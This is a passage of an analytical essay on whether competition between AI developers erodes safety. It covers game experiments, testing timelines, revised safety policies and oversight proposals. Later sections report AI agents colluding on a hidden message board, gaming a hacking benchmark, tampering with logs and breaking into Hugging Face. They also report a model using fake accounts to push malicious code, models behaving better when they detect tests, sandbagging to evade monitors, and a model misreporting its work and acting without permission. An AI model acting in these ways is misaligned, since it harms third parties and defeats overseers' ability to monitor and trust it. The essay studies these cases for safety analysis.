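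The other player's behaviour was a much better predictor. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This supports the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors. However, people's choices depended on the whole history of the game, so the figure does not isolate cause and effect.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one statistical model, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers did not control for each player's first choice. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe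 again. The researchers had not planned any of this analysis in advance.

The game's rules may also explain part of the pattern. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose can choose Unsafe every time and earn more in each round without risk. In a real race, a company in second place that caused an AI catastrophe would suffer its effects too.

For the same reason, the experiment is a poor guide to how people would treat the risk of a global disaster. A player who always chose Safe could not suffer a setback, whatever the other player did, but in a real race a careful developer could still be harmed by its rival's mistake. Tan's argument suggests that this would make people more reckless, because caution would no longer protect them. But people might also take more care if they were risking everyone's lives rather than a few pounds of their own.

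The experiment also had no group that played alone, so it cannot show that competition made people choose Unsafe more often, which the second premise requires.

### The same game with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports a version in which language models played against each other. In the first five rounds of two-player races, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People averaged 56%.

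Falling behind had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. The pattern reversed when a few words in the instructions gave it a personality from the top of a scale of risk tolerance. It then chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The larger models may well have done better, but the results are still weak evidence about how an AI would advise a company in a real race.

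### Whether the leader or the laggard cuts safety

On balance, the models suggest that the laggard is usually more reckless than the leader. When Emery-Xu and colleagues remove luck from their model, the laggard's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's, so it takes half as much care when e = 0.5 and none when e = 1. Stafford and colleagues expect a capable laggard to gamble if it is hostile enough. The experiment with people provides weak evidence for the same conclusion.

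In *AI 2027*, the leader makes the decisive choice. This is consistent with the 2013 model, in which the leader's safety matters because the leader's AI is the one that gets built. Suppose full precautions would delay OpenBrain by six months. Its two-month lead would cover a third of that delay, so with e = 1 it would take a third of the possible precautions and run a 67% risk of disaster. If e were a third or less, it could take them all. The six-month figure is only an illustration, but it shows how much the risk depends on OpenBrain's belief that losing to China would be about as bad as losing control of its AI.

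The same formula explains November poorly. A three-month lead should allow OpenBrain to take half of the precautions, but the company continues anyway.

DeepCent, which makes a quick alignment fix in the slowdown ending, fits the theory better. Its choice matters even if OpenBrain finishes first, because a misaligned system can do harm even if the loser built it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as overall safety depends more on the loser's precautions, since each side then bears the risk of the other's carelessness and has less reason to be careful itself. A leader that slows down on its own may therefore avoid building a dangerous system while its rival still builds one.

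## Whether competition has shortened safety testing, 2023 to 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days. If competition was the reason, the story is real-world evidence for the second premise, that a narrow lead makes developers cut safety. But people who cite it tend to treat three claims as one: that testing time fell, that competition made it fall, and that the models were less safe as a result. Testing time did fall after GPT-4, though it hasn't kept falling, and competition probably contributed. There is very little evidence either way on whether the models were less safe.

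### How long testers have had

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 after about six months of testing. Two years later it sometimes gave testers less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises a Financial Times story. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and also found that the tests had become less thorough. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's new safety framework.

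OpenAI tested GPT-4o, released in May 2024, for either one week or about ten, depending on what counts as testing. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had been working on early versions since the start of March, about ten weeks before the launch.

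That March date comes from a list in the blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude did the research, mostly from the system cards that companies publish about their models, and miclchen checked and corrected some of it. The list covers only outside testers, and only models with a published figure.

The time outside testers had with OpenAI's models doesn't show a steady decline. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025. It then spent about three weeks on o3 (OpenAI's system card says 15 days) and three weeks on GPT-5, which it first received four weeks before the release. SecureBio, which tests whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it had 18 days between first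 getting access to that model and delivering its final report.

The fall from months to days therefore depends on starting the comparison with GPT-4, which was unusual because OpenAI began recruiting testers for it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out and set off the commercial race. Outside testers have mostly had more time since o1-preview than they had for that model.

Anthropic has a better reputation for caution, but its published testing times are shorter. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain's AI safety institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The British institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with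 Opus 4.6. These figures exclude Anthropic's own testing, which may have lasted much longer.

### Late and missing reports

A company can test a model properly without publishing the results, so a missing report is weak evidence that testing was skipped. Without a report, though, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was tested properly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes evaluations as society's early warning system for catastrophe. They are of little use for this purpose if the warning comes after the model is released.

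In 2025, at least three companies released models without publishing a safety report at the time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a safety report six weeks later. Before the report came out, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

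OpenAI's 2026 record is better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) are each dated the day the model was released. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to trusted partners only before launching it publicly. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, the US government had asked for this to allow time to assess the model. METR (2026) published a summary of its tests 13 days before the public launch.

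| Date | Model or event | What happened | Source | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | About six months of testing | City AM | System card dates the recruiting of testers to August 2022 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Tests for catastrophic risks reportedly took one week | Washington Post | Did not cut corners, though the launch was stressful |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model card about three weeks late | TechCrunch | First release was experimental |
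| April 2025 | OpenAI's testing in general | Reported cut from months to days | City AM | Pointed to its new framework |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | No system card | TechCrunch | Not a frontier model |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Model card six weeks late | TechCrunch | Adviser said xAI had run tests |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two outside testers had less than a week | Charnock and colleagues | Called it "fairly short notice" |
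| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | British institute had three working days | miclchen | Gave the figure in its own system card |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Limited preview before public launch | Hiscott and colleagues | Agreed to the government's request |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | System card on release day | OpenAI | None needed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio had 18 days; system card on release day | SecureBio | Fixed a weakness that SecureBio found |

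### Promises that depend on rivals

Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI revised its policy on which safeguards dangerous models need. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this statement soon drew criticism.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets several conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then lower its safeguards only in the relevant area of capability, and only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

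The reasoning behind the clause is fairly good for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will go to whichever model refuses least, so once an unguarded model is available, refusals by OpenAI's models prevent less harm. The reasoning fails for misalignment, because a rival's system that might turn on its operators doesn't make OpenAI's own system safer, and two such systems are presumably worse than one. The condition about overall risk ought to rule out relaxing safeguards in that case, but OpenAI would judge whether it was met. And if the least careful developer kept getting less careful, the condition that OpenAI stay more careful than the rival would let it keep relaxing its own safeguards.

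Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version dropped this commitment. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost quotes the company blaming "heightened competition" along with weak regulation.

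Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected to face that choice, though the policy concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up in two situations. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither promise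 covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in most of the scenarios. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Its policy now more or less makes the leader's caution depend on the size of its lead, as in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made it somewhat harder to justify going ahead on the grounds that rivals are dangerous anyway. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve the risk report. The report must also explain how Anthropic's safeguards compare with its competitors'. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of those who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless.

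This is the clearest case of competition changing a safety practice, since Anthropic itself named competition as a reason. Competition is also a convenient explanation, because it sounds better than wanting revenue and supports Anthropic's argument for regulating everyone. The change concerned a promise about future models, not the length of tests. Anthropic was already giving outside testers less than a week while the old promise was in force.

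### Other reasons for shorter tests

OpenAI's own explanation in April 2025 was mostly technical. Advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had therefore built automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still do "deep dives" to check that these tests were measuring the right things. But under the framework, if a model scores below preset levels on the automated tests, OpenAI's safety advisers may recommend no further action. Relying on the automated tests in this way is quicker, but it is also more likely to miss dangers nobody thought to write a test for, which the experts who probed GPT-4 by hand were there to find.

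Companies also release models in smaller steps than they used to. METR's tests of four OpenAI models in 2025 add up to about nine weeks. If those models were successive versions of much the same model, that total is a fairer comparison with GPT-4's six months than the length of any single test. But small steps can't explain why METR had six days with o1-preview, which was OpenAI's first reasoning model and a bigger change than most.

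Meanwhile, safety reports have become longer. The system card for GPT-6 Astra has about 50 pages on the model's alignment and on how well people can monitor its reasoning. It includes outside tests by Britain's AI safety institute and Apollo. A long report shows that a company examined many issues, but not how long it spent on each.

These explanations are probably all partly true, and they don't rule out competition as a cause. OpenAI used automated tests to release sooner, but a company with no rivals could have used them to do far more testing in the same six months.

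A company may also rush for reasons other than competition. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI start-ups probably face pressure to survive as well as to dominate the market, which further reduces the care they take. A start-up spending billions needs revenue even if its nearest rival is two years behind, so ending the race would not remove this pressure.

The timing also counts against the view that competition explains most of the change. Competition did not ease after early 2025, yet OpenAI gave METR more time with o3 and GPT-5 than with the two models before them. Bad publicity may have contributed to the longer testing time for GPT-5, but it can't explain the longer time for o3, because METR must have started testing o3 before the Financial Times story appeared.

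### Whether the models were less safe

With more time, testers can design experiments for a particular model, repeat them and fix the ones that go wrong. Charnock and colleagues argue that this makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability or overestimate one.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the best example of a short testing period leaving a gap. Apollo received a first version on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. It declined to give any formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. People therefore knew less about the model at its release than they could have a few weeks later. That doesn't mean the model was dangerous, and nobody has shown that a longer test would have changed Anthropic's decision to release it.

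SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a few weeks can be enough to find and fix a weakness in a model's safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate software that blocks them. When SecureBio switched to a version without the blocking software, the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused all along, so the weakness was in the refusal training, which serves as a backup to the blocking software. SecureBio delivered its first findings after four days, but changing the model and retesting it took more time.

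Longer testing would not have solved every problem. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted such cases, and another month of testing would not have settled that question. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had the right to approve what METR published. But METR could read the model's raw reasoning and use a version without the usual restrictions, which may be more useful than extra weeks with the ordinary product.

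### Competing on safety

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks rivalry can also make companies more careful, which he calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have told them. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

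His evidence is his own account of his company's influence, but there are other signs that caution can benefit a company. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors did not punish the delay, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks and was the subject of rumours about a breakthrough in codebreaking.

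OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said in August that new safeguards were guiding how fast the company developed models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days later, then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after poor results in alignment tests.

Competition on safety probably works best for things that recruits, customers and investors can easily see, such as a delay announced by the chief executive. The number of days an outside tester had with a model is harder to notice, because it is usually in the middle of a system card, if the company gives it at all. This may be why a company that recruits on its reputation for safety can still give outside testers so little time.

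### What the law now requires

Of these rules, only the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a figure for testing time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. METR received GPT-5 almost exactly 20 business days before its release. SecureBio got GPT-6.2 Astra about 16 working days before launch, and the British institute had only three days with Opus 4.6. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The code also says outside testers should have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues complain, does not explain what that means in practice.

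California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety report on a new frontier model no later than its release. This probably explains some of the improvement since 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document matching its practices to the Californian law and the EU code (OpenAI 2026). New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither state law sets a minimum time for testing.

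The Californian law mainly requires companies to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

Outside audits are still largely voluntary. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators embedded in the company, which the voluntary White House accord of September also encourages. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment publicly on its risk reports within 30 days, but it has to obtain a review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the trust requests one. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait.

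### Data that could settle the question

To find out whether competition shortens safety testing, researchers would need to know, for every major model, when the company finished the version it meant to release, when each tester got that version and stopped testing it, and when the company originally planned to launch it. Companies have published some of these dates for some models, and they chose which ones to publish.

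*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes that developers file a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. They could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The proposal is meant to guarantee time for testing before internal use, but it would also produce part of this record, because the filing would give each test a start date that the company could not change afterwards.

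With such dates, the most informative cases would be surprise releases by rivals. Suppose a company plans four weeks of testing, a competitor unexpectedly launches a strong model, and the company then launches its own two weeks early. Automated tests and smaller steps could not explain the change, because the company knew about both when it made the plan. If this happened after most surprise releases and rarely at other times, that would be strong evidence that competition shortens testing. If planned and actual testing times hardly differed, competition might still have shortened the plans themselves. Researchers would then have to compare companies with and without close rivals, but hardly any companies at the frontier lack close rivals.

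It would be easier to study whether shorter tests make models less safe. Companies could let outside testers continue after the launch until they have had the full 20 business days, and publish what the testers find in the extra time. OpenAI's red-teamers kept working on GPT-4o for about six weeks after its release, so some findings of this kind may already exist.

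## Whether a leader would stop on seeing signs of misalignment

Longer testing helps only if the company acts on the results. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee hears the evidence against Agent-4 and votes 6–4 to keep using it. Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly assumed this outcome. Since the summer of 2026, several companies have found their models doing things nobody had asked them to do, and their real decisions can be compared with that vote.

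### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. It meant to keep many of the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they could all reach a service that supplied software packages. On 12 May one agent left a note there asking the others for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent got the service to send requests to the internet on its behalf. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled the next stage did not realise how much it mattered.

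In early July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, and OpenAI went back to testing the models' hacking skills. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

In the test, called ExploitGym, agents must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on those tasks started looking for answers on outside websites, and from 11 July they used leaked access tokens and previously unknown security flaws to take over servers at Hugging Face.

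In an investigation summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). None of this could have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not run the check they were worried about.

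Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, the day the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked the incident to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and announced the link the next day, more than seven weeks after its staff had first seen agents misbehaving.

OpenAI has since isolated its test environments better. It also monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models in all training and tests where they can use tools. For the most severe alarms, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is an improvement on OpenBrain, where those who doubt the model have to prove their case. But the rule covers one activity at a time, and a company could follow it without considering whether to stop using a model altogether.

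### Bad habits or bad goals

OpenAI mostly blames the agents' behavior on their training and on missing safeguards. In training, the models had earned rewards by probing the systems around them for shortcuts, and they rarely gave up on a task even when it seemed impossible. The tests also ran without the protections in the versions customers use. When OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and software to a similar test, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

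Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm behaved like a fanatical collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could take over much of the internet.

The evidence fits both readings, but these agents were not much like Agent-4. Agent-4 hides its aims, whereas one of the OpenAI agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on. OpenAI thinks its current monitors would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in. Some agents refused to take part, which is hard to explain if they all shared a single hidden goal. The incident does show that a company can miss misalignment that isn't hidden if it doesn't look in the right place.

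Other developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One case happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

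In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately allowed it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

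*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often concludes that the people it attacks are part of the simulation, but on grounds that don't hold up. It also often attacks in situations where, when asked directly, it states that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. If the reasons a model writes down don't drive its behaviour, reading them is a poor way to learn its goals.

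### Better results from models that notice tests

Newer models do better, at least in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in deliberately weakened test environments, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI built traps from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, and that GPT-5.6 Sol went for them in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none.

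But newer models are also better at noticing tests. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic used a narrower measure and found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

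The worry is that a model can tell tests from real work, since one that suspected a test everywhere might behave well everywhere. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then cheated 7% of the time instead of 34%. The same line hardly changed the behaviour of Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one kind of task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, if a company's tests were as obvious as that line, they would reveal only about a fifth of Fable 5.2's cheating.

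A model can also become more dangerous when it suspects it is being tested, as when Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated. When AISI and Anthropic investigated that incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The two organizations disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra are also mixed. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Its system card also records more signs that it knew it was being tested and, in some tests, more success at evading monitors that read its reasoning. AISI sees this as part of a trend. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill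 and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

All this supports the claim that signs of misalignment will be inconclusive. It's much weaker evidence that any current system has the hidden, lasting goals that make Agent-4 dangerous. Cheating on a test counts as misalignment in this literature, but a model can cheat without any plan beyond the test.

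### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI locked away the weights of the main model involved. It paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, then continued with smaller runs under stricter controls. It held back one large training run until 28 August.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the pause days after Anthropic insisted it did not need to slow down. OpenAI therefore gave up time while a close rival publicly declined to. This is the best evidence so far against the fourth premise, that those in charge continue anyway.

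However, OpenAI had much stronger reasons to stop than OpenBrain's committee has. Its agents had hacked another company, and this was publicly known. It also worried that Astra might reach a critical level of hacking ability, and later concluded that it had. The committee has only some odd test results and detectors known for false alarms. The model OpenAI locked away was a research prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had taken part in the hack on a smaller scale, but the measures OpenAI listed did not include withdrawing that model.

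AISI, which has no competitors, paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its own incident. It was able to resume most of its evaluations at the start of October, about two months after it reported the incident, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But a pause does far less harm to a government institute than to a company with customers, so this comparison doesn't show that OpenAI would have paused for longer without a race.

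OpenAI and the *New York Times* give different accounts of why nobody stopped the agents earlier. OpenAI admits that it handled early warnings poorly and says the leaders of its July response did not know what the agents were doing. On that account, nobody in charge knowingly took the risk. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the *New York Times* reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking. That would be closer to the fourth premise, although neither account shows that fear of a competitor was the reason.

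### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

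Here a company acted on alignment tests without a public disaster involving that model. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by doing so. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for a better model. OpenAI planned to focus on the safety of later models that it expected to be even more capable.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with extra monitoring, although it reported that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In tests of whether it could evade monitoring, the model sometimes escaped detection by deliberately underperforming, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also called it its most aligned model to date. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra despite similar concerns.

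OpenAI held back the model that clearly failed its alignment tests and released two that did better but were harder to monitor. The releases may well have been sensible, since passing a test is some evidence of good behaviour, but they resemble the compromise of OpenBrain's chief executive, which was to continue work with better monitoring. Three decisions by one company are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the scenarios are right to make the evidence against Agent-4 circumstantial, because a model that failed as openly as GPT-6.1 Astra would be much easier to stop.

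### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. One is the Hugging Face incident, which he thinks every company should treat as its own. The other is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Studying that year's models to learn about the risks of later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so, not that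 training should halt.

The plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get much the same access as employees, check that the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its rivals do.
- **Coordination among democracies.** AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to arrange, so it needs government support.
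- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, particularly China, and work out how to verify them.

Only the first step binds Anthropic regardless of what others do, and it doesn't limit the company's speed. It could still make the second step easier, because companies can slow down together only if each can see that the others aren't racing in secret. The third depends on the US government, and Trump has refused to slow down or cooperate with China.

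In November Amodei proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Anthropic had by then taken some such steps voluntarily, including its trial of a 14-day wait, and hoped to formalise them over time. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, which is a much higher bar than suspecting that one system is misaligned.

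Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the first essay. Employees of frontier AI companies have also published an open letter on pacing. Their support matters because the plan needs rivals to join in. But replying favourably required no sacrifice, and nobody yet knows what either man would give up.

Karpf thinks that Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can fine them heavily. He says evaluators at Anthropic would either depend on money from people invested in the company or earn far less than the staff around them, and many would end up applying for jobs there. He also quotes the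 critic SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also wants a slower pace, but he thinks Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate. He argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, even if it does so to set an example on safety. He agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

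Karpf's objection about self-interest is weaker than his objection about enforcement. Most leaders would gain from freezing the order of the race, so slowing down can sometimes serve a leader's interests, which the scenarios tend to neglect. But an evaluator who finds a problem can only report it, and Anthropic's executives would still decide whether to stop.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of control over the most advanced models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that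 the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord does not rule out later laws. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

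The accord's most useful feature is that its monitoring covers training, so a company can't comply by checking only the models it sells. But none of its four layers defines how much evidence of misalignment should make a company stop, and it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. The accord might have helped OpenAI in May, when a warning failed to reach the right people, but it would do less for OpenBrain, whose oversight committee gets the warning and decides to continue anyway.

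### Stopping the system that does the research

No company in these cases announced that it would stop using a model its own researchers relied on. OpenAI shelved a product and delayed training runs. Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks in November, but its staff still had the current one.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses more than two-thirds of its research speed when it switches from Agent-4 to a safer model. A company that shelves a product doesn't face this loss, because it can keep using the model internally and put the computing power that would have served customers into more research.

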